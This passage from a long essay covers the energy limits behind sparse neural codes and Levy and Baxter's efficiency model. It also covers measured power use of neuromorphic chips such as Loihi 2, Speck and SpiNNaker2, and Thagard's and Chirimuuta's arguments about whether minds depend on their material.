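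The switch from 2.4 to 2.2 billion looks deliberate, though AI Impacts treats it as a small error. The calculation divides up only the pump's share, which excludes the 0.2 billion used to release and recycle transmitter.

An average of 0.16 spikes per second means that each neuron fires about once every six seconds on average. Lennie treated ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. One neuron in 312 could fire at that rate if all the others stayed silent.

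The result is sensitive to some of its inputs. If the pump took 40 per cent of the cortex's energy, the sustainable rate would fall to 0.02 spikes a second, and at 60 per cent it would rise to 0.30. Lennie also tried a set of fairly extreme values that all reduced the energy needed per spike or increased the energy available, and the rate still reached only 0.94. The later finding that mammalian spikes waste little sodium has a limited effect on this estimate, because synaptic currents account for over half of the energy Lennie assigned to a spike. Applying the factor of 1.24 to the rest would raise the rate to about 0.22.

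A more recent estimate of the energy supply supports the same conclusion. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) calculates that a neuron in human cortex has 1.94 billion ATP molecules available per second for all purposes. By Lennie's figures, that is too little for even one spike per second, even if the neuron used energy for nothing else.

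The energy supply is not completely fixed, however. Lennie cites scans in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about half when people went from darkness to a flickering pattern. That increase would support roughly one neuron in 63 firing at the strong rate, if the neurons had been silent in the dark. But the whole cortex could not sustain much higher rates for long. At an average of 1.8 spikes a second, it would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Lennie concludes that the brain must adjust local blood flow to direct energy where it is needed, and that selective attention may partly serve to keep total activity within the energy supply.

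This is indirect evidence of sparse activity, because Lennie inferred the firing rate from the energy supply and did not record it.

### Information per unit of energy

Lennie calculated a limit on how active the cortex can be, but even a brain with spare energy might benefit from keeping most of its neurons quiet. Levy and Baxter explained why in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996).

A simple version of their argument divides time into short slots. A neuron fires in a fraction p of the slots, at random as far as a receiver can tell. The average information per slot, in bits, is

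H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when the neuron fires in half the slots. Now suppose each slot has a fixed energy cost b, whether or not the neuron fires, and a spike adds a cost s. The average cost per slot is b + sp, so the quantity to maximise is H(p)/(b + sp). Setting its derivative to zero gives

(b + sp) log₂[(1 − p)/p] = s H(p)

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

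p = (1 − p)^r, where r = (b + s)/b

r is the energy used in a slot with a spike divided by the energy used in a silent one. The best p is one half when a spike uses no extra energy (r = 1), and it falls as r rises.

Take a fixed cost of 1 unit and a spike cost of 99 units, so that r is 100. The best p is then about 0.033:

| Share of slots with a spike | Bits per slot | Energy per slot | Bits per unit of energy |
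|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.020 |

A neuron carries the most information when it fires half the time, but it then carries less than half as much information per unit of energy as one that fires 3.3 per cent of the time. Firing very rarely is also wasteful, because the neuron uses a fixed amount of energy whether or not it fires and conveys almost no information.

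Values of r near 100 are realistic. *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development* uses a range from 40 to 120 for the energy of a spike in an axon relative to the energy of leakage at rest, which gives a best p between about 6.6 and 2.9 per cent. Lennie compared the energy used by ten spikes in a fifth of a second with the energy used at rest over the same time, and found an optimum of about 3 per cent. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* also includes the brain's supporting cells in the fixed energy use, which lowers r and so allows slightly more activity.

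The best p depends only on the ratio of the two energy demands, so it would stay the same if both fell a thousandfold. A sparse code can therefore be efficient whether a system uses a lot of energy or very little, and whether its supply is plentiful or scarce. Engineers can save energy with sparse activity in chips for the same reason.

Lennie estimates that the energy supply supports strong signals in only about 0.3 per cent of cortical neurons, a tenth of the most efficient share. At most about a tenth of the cortex could therefore run at that share at any one time.

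### Computing and communicating

Neurons communicate over distances with spikes and compute by combining the signals they receive. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimated the energy each process uses. The brain takes in roughly 20 watts of glucose, of which computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

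This seems to conflict with Howarth and colleagues, who estimate that half of all signalling energy in rat cortex is used on the receiving side of synapses, where a neuron combines its inputs. Part of the difference comes from how Levy and Calvert divide the energy budget, so the figure of 35 depends on what counts as computation.

One test of whether energy efficiency shaped the brain compares two estimates of how many synaptic signals it takes to make a neuron fire. Anatomical and physiological data gave an estimate of 2,500, while calculating the number that yields the most bits per joule gave 2,000. These are close enough to suggest that energy efficiency influenced the brain's design. Yet the same work found that neurons compute about a hundred million times less efficiently than physics would ideally allow, so natural selection may have saved energy only within the limits of working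 cells.

If communication takes so much energy, it matters which kind of sparse activity a brain uses. A brain could represent a scene with many neurons firing a little or a few firing vigorously. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* points out that spreading spikes over many neurons would be fine if energy use depended only on the number of spikes. It argues that communication's high energy demand favours fewer neurons, each sending enough information to justify the energy it uses. This conclusion requires each neuron that takes part to use extra energy, on top of the energy for each spike. The simple model above doesn't include this extra energy, because silent neurons use the fixed amount too.

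### Networks trained to save energy

Saving energy may also explain what neurons signal. In predictive coding, the brain suppresses signals it expects and passes on mainly those it doesn't. This is one form of the predictive processing that Seth uses in his account of consciousness. Researchers usually build predictive coding into their models by hand. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tried to get it to emerge without building it in.

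They showed artificial networks pictures of handwritten digits in numerical order, starting again at zero after nine. Each of the 784 units received the brightness of one pixel, x, plus a signal, p, from the other units. Training could change only the connections between units. Its aim was to make the total input to each unit,

a = p + x,

as close to zero as possible, on average. The researchers chose this target as a stand-in for the energy that real neurons use on spikes and synapses. Training the networks to reduce only their output worked less well, because they silenced themselves with very strong inhibitory connections, which would be costly in a brain.

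The trained networks learned to cancel the digit that was coming next, and did so more accurately as the sequence went on. Most units with a clear role responded to surprises, while about 17 others carried predictions. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network's estimated energy use stopped falling during a sequence, whereas disabling the same number of other units had little effect. The results were similar with colour photographs, although far fewer prediction units emerged.

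The experiment is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. A unit's total input is zero when the signal from the rest of the network exactly cancels the incoming pixel, so training a network to bring that total to zero is the same as training it to predict its input, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the split between prediction units and error units was still a discovery, since nothing in the training target required it. That seems fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the one that saving energy produces prediction.

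In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extended the approach to more realistic neurons that communicate by spikes. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) extended it to eye movements by giving a network patches of natural scenes and information about each upcoming movement. The network learned to predict its input after each movement by computing where its gaze was in the scene. All these studies show that an energy target can lead to predictive codes, but they don't show that brains have such codes because of energy limits.

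### Other reasons for a sparse code

Sparse activity would be useful even if energy were unlimited, partly because it helps with memory. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores each memory as a pattern of active neurons. If half the neurons are active in each pattern, two random patterns will share about 250 active neurons, and learning one may disturb the other. If only 20 are active, two random patterns will share fewer than one on average. The network can then store many more separate memories, although each holds less detail.

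Sparse codes can also be easier for other neurons to read. If a few neurons fire strongly for faces and rarely for anything else, a cell that detects faces needs input only from those few. In a dense code, it might have to combine signals from thousands of neurons that also respond to many other things.

Long before Lennie's calculation, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that brains use very few active neurons, though Lennie notes that he did so on different grounds. Levy and Baxter took Barlow's phrase "economy of impulses" to refer to codes with little redundancy. They proposed also counting the energy that spikes use, which added a reason for sparse codes to those already given.

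Wiring constraints are harder to separate from energy constraints. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, list both geometry and energy among the constraints on how the cortex evolved. Long axons take up space and have to grow, but they also increase the energy each spike uses. In Lennie's energy budget, sending a spike along the axon accounts for a third of the energy it uses. A need to save wire would explain why most connections are short better than it would explain why most neurons are silent. Brains also don't save as much wire as they could. According to *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, nervous systems keep some long connections that reduce the number of steps a signal takes.

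Some neurons in the visual system have firing rates that roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and few high ones. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) examined the suggestion that neurons fire this way to save energy. Without noise, an exponential distribution carries the most information for a given average rate. But this pattern does not establish whether energy limits shaped the code, because the need to keep memories separate could set the average rate as easily as the need to save ATP.

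Predictive coding can also be explained without an energy limit. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* treats prediction as a direct result of coding any orderly sequence efficiently. Engineers developed a form of predictive coding in the 1950s to compress signals, so a brain with limited capacity for information could benefit from it too, however much energy it had.

A good test would look for something that only the energy explanation predicts. In Levy and Baxter's model, the best level of activity depends on the ratio r, which the memory and readout explanations give no reason to expect. Comparing humans with rats would not help much. Lennie estimates that a human neuron uses 3.3 times as much energy per spike as a rat neuron and 2.6 times as much at rest, so r differs by only about a quarter. If the best p were 3.3 per cent in rats, it would be about 2.8 per cent in humans,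 a difference that would be very hard to detect. The limited energy supply probably helped make the brain's code sparse, since spikes use so much energy, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

### A limit in the past and a limit now

Even if limited energy was the main cause of the brain's sparse code, the limit could have acted over evolution or within an animal's lifetime. Over evolution, animals with wasteful brains may have needed more food and left fewer offspring, so later generations inherited sparser codes. Within a lifetime, the limit acts on a cell only if a change in the cell's energy supply would change what the cell does.

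In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. This suggests that larger brains evolved by adding neurons, each with a nearly fixed energy budget, but it does not show that neurons in a well-fed person are short of energy.

The small rise in energy use during mental effort is also ambiguous. It might mean that the brain is already near its limit, but a system can use a steady amount of power without being short of it. Jamadar and colleagues' alternative explanation is that most of the brain's energy goes to upkeep and to activity that continues whether or not someone is doing a task. This background activity also lets neurons respond quickly when a task begins.

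The evidence that energy limits neurons in the present is stronger. The brain stores very little energy compared with what it uses, so it depends on a constant supply from the blood. In mice on restricted food, the estimated amount of ATP used for synaptic currents in the visual cortex fell by 29 per cent, according to *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* proposes that each neuron's regulation of its own energy drives the activity of the networks around it.

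Only a present limit of this kind counts as energy feedback. Ali's networks show that a code can persist after the pressure that produced it is gone. During training, the energy target determined how the connections changed. After training, the networks kept cancelling predictable input without an energy target, on a computer that had all the electricity it needed.

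## How spiking chips save energy, and how much they draw

An ordinary computer, like the one that ran Ali's networks, does about the same amount of work no matter how few of the network's units are active, but a neuromorphic chip can skip the work for inactive units. How much energy this saves depends on what else the chip uses energy for.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip represents bits as voltages on wires and transistors, each of which acts as a small capacitor. Charging a capacitance C to the supply voltage V and discharging it again takes

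E = C × V²

from the supply, and all of it ends up as heat. A circuit that doesn't switch uses none of this energy. In most digital chips, though, a clock signal keeps parts of the circuit switching even when there is nothing to compute. Speck, a small vision chip from the company SynSense, has no such clock. As Yao, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip*, explain, its circuit blocks pass data along by request and acknowledgement, so idle logic stays still. The 152 small processors on a SpiNNaker2 chip do have clocks, but each one sleeps until a message arrives, according to *SpiNNaker2* (2024).

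Chips also lose energy through leakage, because a transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. Leakage continues as long as the circuit has power, even if the circuit is idle.

Moving data and reading memory are also mostly switching, but over longer wires and larger circuits, so engineers count them separately. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, put one addition at about 0.054 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending a one-bit spike to the next core on Intel's first Loihi chip takes about 3 picojoules, or 55 times as much, because the network has to route a packet containing the spike and an address. Reading one 64-bit word from a separate memory chip takes about 1,300 picojoules, as much as some 24,000 additions.

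These figures undermine a common explanation that spiking networks save energy by replacing multiplications with additions, which use less energy. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that operations at synapses account for only 1 per cent of the energy in a spiking version of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) estimates the share at 86.3 per cent for a fault detector on Loihi. The second estimate divides up the energy differently, into only synaptic operations and neuron updates, so the energy for reading memory must be inside one of those categories or missing.

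### When sparse activity pays

For most purposes, two terms are enough to describe a chip's power:

P = P_static + E_event × r

P_static is the power the chip draws when no events arrive, E_event is the energy each event adds (including its share of memory and data movement), and r is the number of events per second.

Suppose each event takes 20 picojoules. A busy network that produces a billion events a second then draws 20 milliwatts for events, and a sparser network that does the same job with a tenth as many draws 2 milliwatts. If static power is 1 milliwatt, the sparser network cuts the total from 21 to 3 milliwatts, a saving of 86 per cent. If static power is 1 watt, the total falls from 1,020 to 1,002 milliwatts, a saving of less than 2 per cent. Engineers would then do better to reduce the static power or give the chip more work. Levy and Baxter's reasoning about neurons leads to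 the same conclusion, since high fixed energy use favours more activity.

Speck is close to the first case. Its processor draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest. Yao and colleagues tested it on recordings of hand gestures from an event camera, a sensor whose pixels send signals only when the brightness changes. An ordinary spiking network drew 9.5 milliwatts in total and produced about a million spikes. A version that learned to ignore half the input drew 3.8 milliwatts and produced 400,000 spikes. Excluding resting power, the draw fell by a factor of 2.7 and the spikes by 2.5, much as the equation predicts. The match was worse for recordings of people walking at night, where the draw fell by a factor of 3.9 and the spikes by only 2.2, probably because some spikes trigger far more work than others.

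The same two gesture networks also ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which draws 30 watts at rest and drew about 30.08 watts in total when running either network. Speck's advantage of several thousand times on this task therefore comes mostly from the GPU's resting power.

Loihi 2, Intel's current research chip, can be close to the second case. In *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026) used a board with 16 of these chips to recognise faults in a toy car from its sound. The board drew 16.20 watts while working and 16.05 watts while idle. Activity added 0.043 millijoules per sound sample, compared with 20.2 on a conventional server processor, so the chip seems 474 times as efficient. With static power included, Loihi 2 used 4.6 millijoules per sample and the server processor used 32.8, which makes Loihi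 2 about seven times as efficient.

Even sevenfold overstates the saving for a monitor that listens all day. The researchers ran a million samples back to back, but a monitor that checked one second of sound every second would be idle nearly all the time. At the idle power implied by their measurements, the Loihi 2 board would use about 16 joules for each second of sound and the server processor about 30, unless they could sleep between checks.

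Much of this waste comes from the board, not the spiking circuits. The network used only 74 of about 2,000 cores and would probably fit on one chip. Nesbit and colleagues project that a single-chip system would draw 1.93 watts in total, though they have not measured this. The system's built-in conventional x86 processors would account for 1.56 watts of that, and static power for the neuromorphic cores would account for 0.22 watts.

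### From one operation to a whole machine

Published figures for neuromorphic chips can refer to a single operation, a completed task or a whole machine. Papers on Loihi 2 often report dynamic power, which is total power minus idle power. In *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026), the chip drew a few milliwatts of dynamic power while working out an object's position and orientation, about 1 per cent of what a small conventional processor needed for a more accurate method. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that the chip also used much less dynamic energy than a GPU, but the GPU finished sooner, often by a large margin.

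*All On-Board* (2026) reports a more striking result for a network that learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with both the network and the simulation running on the chip. It reports that Loihi 2 drew 600 times less power than a laptop processor during training and was over 1,000 times more energy efficient. The 600 figure cannot include the 1.56 watts that the x86 processors draw, because 600 times that is 936 watts, far more than any laptop uses. When choosing actions after training, the laptop processor used 5,562 microjoules per action in total, while Loihi 2's x86 processors alone used 20 microjoules. Counting their idle power therefore limits the advantage to about 280 times, which is still large.

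A spiking chip's energy advantage also depends on what it is compared with. On a speech task, *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found that a small GPU could use up to 20 times less energy per sample by processing many samples together. This makes a big difference to a data centre, but it doesn't help a device that has to respond to each sound as it comes.

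SpiNNaker2 also uses a lot of energy before and after the computation. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a simulation took 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, orders of magnitude less than on a conventional processor or GPU. But loading the network and retrieving the results took one to two orders of magnitude more energy than on the other machines. The simulation figure is an estimate, obtained by dividing the energy of the whole session according to how long each part lasted. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a more direct method, which uses a test board to measure each part of the chip's power supply separately.

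According to *Constructive community race* (2025), researchers measured the original SpiNNaker machine's power at the wall socket, so their figure includes the fans, power supplies and communications switch. They divided the total energy by the number of synaptic events, which means their figure per event includes a share of the cooling and is not comparable with the 3 picojoules for moving a spike on Loihi.

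Some well-known figures lack the detail needed to compare them. IBM's TrueNorth, a chip from the 2010s, draws 65 milliwatts for a million neurons, according to the title of its design paper, which *Speck* (2023) cites. That is 65 billionths of a watt per neuron, but the task is not included in the title. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* cites gains of up to 101 times over conventional networks for BrainScaleS, a platform that combines analogue and digital circuits, but this ratio cannot be converted into watts. Intel's Hala Point, which Talbi (2025) calls the largest neuromorphic system in *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics*, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its power cannot be calculated by multiplying a result from one Loihi 2 chip, because a machine of that size also needs power for communication and cooling, and its unused chips still leak current.

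The rest of a device can draw more power than its neuromorphic chips. *Realizing Fully-Integrated, Low-Power, Event-Based Pupil Tracking with Neuromorphic Hardware* (Paredes-Vallés, Miyatani and Scheper, 2025) describes a wearable eye tracker with one Speck2f chip for each eye. Each chip drew about 2.5 milliwatts while the wearer followed a smoothly moving dot. The small conventional processor that read their output drew 13.6 milliwatts, more than twice as much as both chips together. The development kit that earlier projects had used drew about 600 milliwatts when idle, though the chip itself idles at half a milliwatt.

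| Scale | Chip and task | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Loihi, moving a spike to the next core | 3 picojoules per bit | Communication only |
| One inference | Loihi 2, fault detection from sound | 0.043 millijoules | Activity only |
| One inference | Same task | 4.6 millijoules | The 16-chip board, working without pause |
| One simulation | SpiNNaker2, generating a trajectory | 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules | Estimated share of a session, without loading |
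| One chip | Speck, recognising gestures | 3.8 milliwatts | Processor without its camera |
| One chip | Speck2f, tracking a pupil in recorded data | 4.2 milliwatts on average | Chip without its development kit |
| Whole device | Eye tracker with two Speck2f chips | About 19 milliwatts | Chips and conventional processor, without the infrared lamps |
| Whole board | Loihi 2, fault detection from sound | 16.2 watts | All 16 chips, most of them unused |

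### Spiking against conventional networks

Comparing a spiking chip with a GPU doesn't show whether the spikes save the energy. A specialised chip running a conventional network might save as much if it also kept its memory close to its processing circuits. Yan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of spiking by comparing pairs of networks on the same hypothetical hardware.

Many spiking networks represent a number by how many spikes a neuron sends within a fixed number of time steps. With seven steps, a neuron can send between zero and seven spikes, so it can represent eight values. A conventional network can send any of these values once, as a three-bit number. In general, a spiking network with T steps has a conventional twin that uses log₂(T + 1) bits per value, rounded up. The twin has the same structure and stores its weights (the connection strengths) with the same precision.

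More time steps let a spiking network make finer distinctions, but its energy use rises much faster with precision than its non-spiking twin's does. Going from 7 steps to 15 more than doubles the number of times a neuron can spike, while the twin needs only one more bit. The chip must also fetch a weight for each spike, unless it can keep the weight at hand between steps.

Whether a spiking network saves energy therefore depends on the number of steps and the spike rate, which is the share of steps in which a neuron fires. A single-step spiking network uses less energy than a non-spiking twin in which 80 per cent of the values are zero if its spike rate is below about 30 per cent. With three steps, the limit falls to about 8 per cent. With five steps and less precise weights, it is 5.7 per cent, so the network saves energy only if each input sends fewer than 0.285 spikes on average over the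 whole calculation.

Yan and colleagues then trained real networks, measured how active they were, and put those measurements into their energy model. These are the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories:

| Time steps | Accuracy, spiking / conventional | Spike rate | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% / 81.7% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
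| 5 | 91.8% / 92.2% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% / 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

The spiking network matched the non-spiking network's energy use only at three time steps, where both were about ten percentage points less accurate than they could be. Spiking language models compared less well on energy because their neurons were more active. A spiking version of Llama-2 with 15 time steps needed 3.8 times the energy of its non-spiking counterpart.

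These ratios come from a model of a chip and are sensitive to how much energy it takes to move a spike. When Yan and colleagues raised and lowered the energy needed to move data by half, the 5.7 per cent threshold ranged from 3.4 to 10.8 per cent. If moving a spike took no more energy per bit than moving ordinary data, the spiking network would use less energy in all twelve VGG16 comparisons, up from one with their standard figures. If each non-zero value were instead encoded in the timing of a single spike, the spiking network would use less energy in seven of the twelve. However, the researchers calculated this from existing activity and did not train networks to use such a code.

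The model also omits the energy needed to schedule events, an omission that probably favours spiking networks. *Sustainable AI* (2025) uses its own formula and reaches a similar conclusion, that fewer steps and fewer spikes save energy, but conventional networks can save a lot by reusing data they have already loaded. That formula leaves out static energy and communication. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* reviewed 13 ways of assessing energy use and found that operations are easy to count, but the counts do not reliably reflect real consumption. Measurements on the chip are reliable, but few developers have access to a chip.

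The strongest case for spiking chips is probably monitoring scenes that rarely change. These image comparisons don't cover it, because a photograph gives a network all its information at once. An event camera facing an empty corridor sends almost no data for hours, so a chip like Speck does almost no computation. A conventional system that analysed every frame would repeat the same work all night.

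### Joules per word

To compare the useful work of brains and machines, *More than MACs* proposes counting spoken words. People talk at around 200 words a minute, so a brain that uses 20 watts spends

20 joules per second ÷ (200 ÷ 60) words per second = 6 joules per word.

Twelve large language models, running on Nvidia's data-centre processors, used clearly less energy per word than the human brain. The comparison counts all of the brain's energy use towards speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body. *More than MACs* defends this because a brain cannot turn those activities off. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy it takes to have a person talk, but not for measuring how efficiently neurons process language.

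The models also depend on batching for their efficiency, whereas a brain is efficient while holding one conversation. In batching, a processor serves many users at once and loads each weight once for all of them. If loading the weights takes 100 units of energy and each user's word adds one, a single user uses 101 units per word, while a hundred users use two units each.

The machines use less energy than the brain per word but mostly more per synaptic event, though neither unit covers everything a brain does. At an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain uses between about 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules per synaptic event, depending on how many synapses it has. Most of the 170 AI processors in one survey used more than 0.3 picojoules per operation, though some low-precision processors came close to that figure or used less. Yan's figure of 0.054 picojoules for an addition is within the brain's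 range, but the 3 picojoules for moving a spike are at least ten times what the brain uses per synaptic event.

### How sparseness gets into a chip

An event-driven chip draws less power when the network running on it is sparse, but designers have to produce that sparseness themselves. They can raise the threshold at which units fire, or make each unit's voltage leak away faster between inputs. In Yan's tests, a stronger leak lowered both the spike rate and the energy used. The layout of the network also matters, since *All in one timestep* found that shortcuts between layers can reduce sparseness unless designers handle them carefully.

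Yao and colleagues found that, without such measures, spiking networks fire at nearly the same overall rate whether the input is important or not. They trained the network to score each stretch of input and discard the less useful half. On Speck, this raised gesture-recognition accuracy from 81 to 90 per cent and cut power by 60 per cent.

Designers can also penalise spikes directly. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights to reduce a total penalty, such as

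total = task error + β × excess activity,

where β determines how much the designers care about activity compared with accuracy. For most layers of their eye tracker, Paredes-Vallés and colleagues defined excess activity as the amount by which a layer exceeded 20 million synaptic operations a second, divided by 20 million. A layer with 25 million operations would add 0.25 to the excess, and one with 15 million would add nothing.

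The researchers chose this limit because most of Speck2f's cores fall behind when they receive more than 30 million operations a second. The penalty was mainly meant to keep the tracker running in real time, but it also saved energy. The researchers trained the network off the chip and then copied the weights to it, so a shortage of energy in Speck2f never affected the weights during training.

A brain and a chip can thus have equally sparse codes for different reasons. A researcher could not tell from spike counts alone whether the code was sparse because glucose was limited, because a designer chose a particular β or because a core could not keep up. Scarcity does influence chips indirectly, since designers often choose a sparse network to make a small battery last, much as scarcity may have influenced brains over evolution. But this does not make a chip depend on its energy supply from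 moment to moment in the way a neuron does.

In a working chip with a steady supply, the input and the network determine the event rate r, which determines the power P. In the power equation, r does not depend on how much energy is left. In the eye tracker, each Speck2f chip drew about 1.5 milliwatts while the wearer's gaze rested on a point. When the eye jumped, thousands of pixels changed, spikes spread through the network, and the draw rose to 6 to 8 milliwatts until the eye settled.

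## Whether the brain's efficiency shows that minds depend on their material

No machine yet does everything a human brain does on 20 watts. Some philosophers and scientists think this is because the brain exploits the particular material it is made of. If so, nobody could move a mind to another material without losing some of its abilities or using vastly more energy. The brain's efficiency would then be a sign that minds depend on living cells, and a chip would not come closer to having a mind just by using less power.

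### Energy and substrate independence

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard used energy to attack substrate independence, the claim that thinking and computing do not depend on any particular kind of material. Functionalists generally accept this claim. His argument runs as follows:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on materials.
3. Therefore information processing depends on materials.
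4. Therefore substrate independence is false.

Information processing clearly depends on energy. Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer has an endless tape and no power supply, so results about what it can compute leave out the energy that every real computer needs. Thagard adds that an animal has to process information fast enough to find food and avoid predators, and that faster processing takes more energy.

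He argues that energy depends on materials, since neurons run on glucose and computers on electricity, and neuromorphic chips can do some of the same tasks as conventional computers with less energy. The chips are a poor example, because most of them use the same silicon technology as conventional processors and save energy mainly through circuit design rather than material.

The step from "information processing depends on materials" to "substrate independence is false" is weaker still. Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. A spreadsheet depends on its hardware in this sense, because a phone and a desktop computer use different amounts of energy to add up the same column of figures, even though they get the same total. Substrate independence is a claim about which computations a material can support, not how much energy they take. Comparing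 the energy two machines use for a task assumes that both can do it.

Thagard acknowledges that his argument is not strictly deductive and claims only that substrate independence fails in some important cases. His argument is more convincing as a claim about what people could actually build. He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. That is 25 million times the brain's 20 watts, and as much as a nuclear power station produces. Supplying that much power would be extremely expensive but possible. To show that nobody could build a mind from other materials, he would need a reason to think the energy required is far greater.

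### Practical medium independence

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta offers such a reason in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She starts from medium independence, a close relative of substrate independence. Morse code is medium-independent because anything that allows short signals, long signals and pauses can carry it, including a lamp, a buzzer or a pencil. Digestion is not medium-independent, because it is defined by particular chemical changes to particular substances. According to *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), philosophers commonly hold that all computation is medium-independent, including any computation in the brain.

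Chirimuuta thinks this view leaves out the question that matters to engineers. Even if another material could in principle run the brain's computations, nobody will build a machine that needs "a data centre the size of Asia". She therefore defines a practical version of the idea. What a system does is practically medium-independent if some mathematical description of the system meets two conditions:

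- People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
- The description is detailed enough to account for everything that researchers have found the system can do.

Silicon and living cells count as fundamentally different materials. Most existing computers don't depend on a particular material, since engineers could build slower or less efficient versions from other components. An artificial brain, however, becomes harder to build the more closely it matches a real one. Engineers can already build artificial neural networks in silicon, including spiking ones, but these leave out the brain's chemistry and learn at very different rates from animals. A model that tracked the brain's molecules might be detailed enough, but simulating biochemistry takes so much computing that Chirimuuta thinks nobody could scale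 it up even to the circuit behind one cognitive task.

Chirimuuta's case therefore depends on how much of the chemistry matters to what the brain can do. Rosa Cao, who gave the earlier example of nitric oxide, has documented many molecular interactions that affect cognition, and argues that each neuron has a set of chemical sensors. As evidence that less of the chemistry matters, Chirimuuta cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Neuroscientists have not settled the question, so Chirimuuta looks to evolution for a general reason to expect that the details matter.

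### Why evolution might favour dependence

Chirimuuta's resource argument starts from the fact that nervous systems take a lot of energy to build and run. A cell needs the fewest resources to send signals when it adapts processes it already has, and many signalling pathways in the brain closely resemble metabolic ones. A system that could work equally well in a very different material could not rely on such details. It would leave much of its material's signalling capacity unused, and would also have to stop the unused properties from interfering, as a computer uses fans to stop heat from disturbing its circuits. Chirimuuta concludes that such a wasteful brain could not have evolved, so the brain is very probably not practically medium-independent.

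*The case against medium independence* (2024) compares two ways of sending messages through the positions of sheep on a hillside. A designer could build electric fences to force the sheep into prearranged positions. Goats would then work just as well, but the fences need materials and power. Alternatively, the people reading the messages could slowly learn to use the sheep's natural wandering. This uses fewer resources and can convey more, but goats wander differently, so replacing the sheep would change the messages.

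She also gives an example in which the bits can be counted. If a raised or lowered arm stands for one or zero, it signals one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm signals log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An analogue code, which uses the whole range of angles, therefore signals more information with the same arm than a digital one.

But the advantage shrinks as the message needs more precision. To signal 8 bits with one arm, the observer would have to tell 256 angles apart, which means cutting random errors to a sixteenth. Averaging repeated readings reduces them only by the square root of the number of readings, so this would take 16² = 256 readings. A digital code would need eight arms. Chirimuuta accepts that digital codes handle noise better and that this has been worth the loss of efficiency in modern computing. But the arm example counts against her earlier statement that medium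 independence is "in principle never the thrifty solution", because which code uses fewer resources depends on the precision required.

Brains seem to face the same trade-off. Much of their signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, while spikes use more energy to send precisely timed signals over long distances. Since spikes are all-or-nothing, they are closer to a digital code. The resource argument is therefore more convincing for chemistry at synapses than for spikes, although spikes usually act by releasing chemicals there.

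Chirimuuta claims only that a practically medium-independent brain would have been much less efficient, so the argument does not require the brain to be perfectly efficient. Levy and Calvert's low estimate of how efficiently neurons compute therefore does not refute it, though the estimate makes it harder to say how much waste evolution could tolerate.

If the argument succeeds, it counts strongly against building human-like minds on neuromorphic chips as well as in conventional neural networks, because the designers of both mostly copy the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence, which she defines as including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware. The only route left would be synthetic biology and artificial life, which she considers unrealistic for now. Neuromorphic engineers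 could still learn from the brain how to save energy, and artificial networks might have an "alien" kind of intelligence. Her conclusion therefore allows for machines that outperform people at many tasks.

### A computation and its implementation

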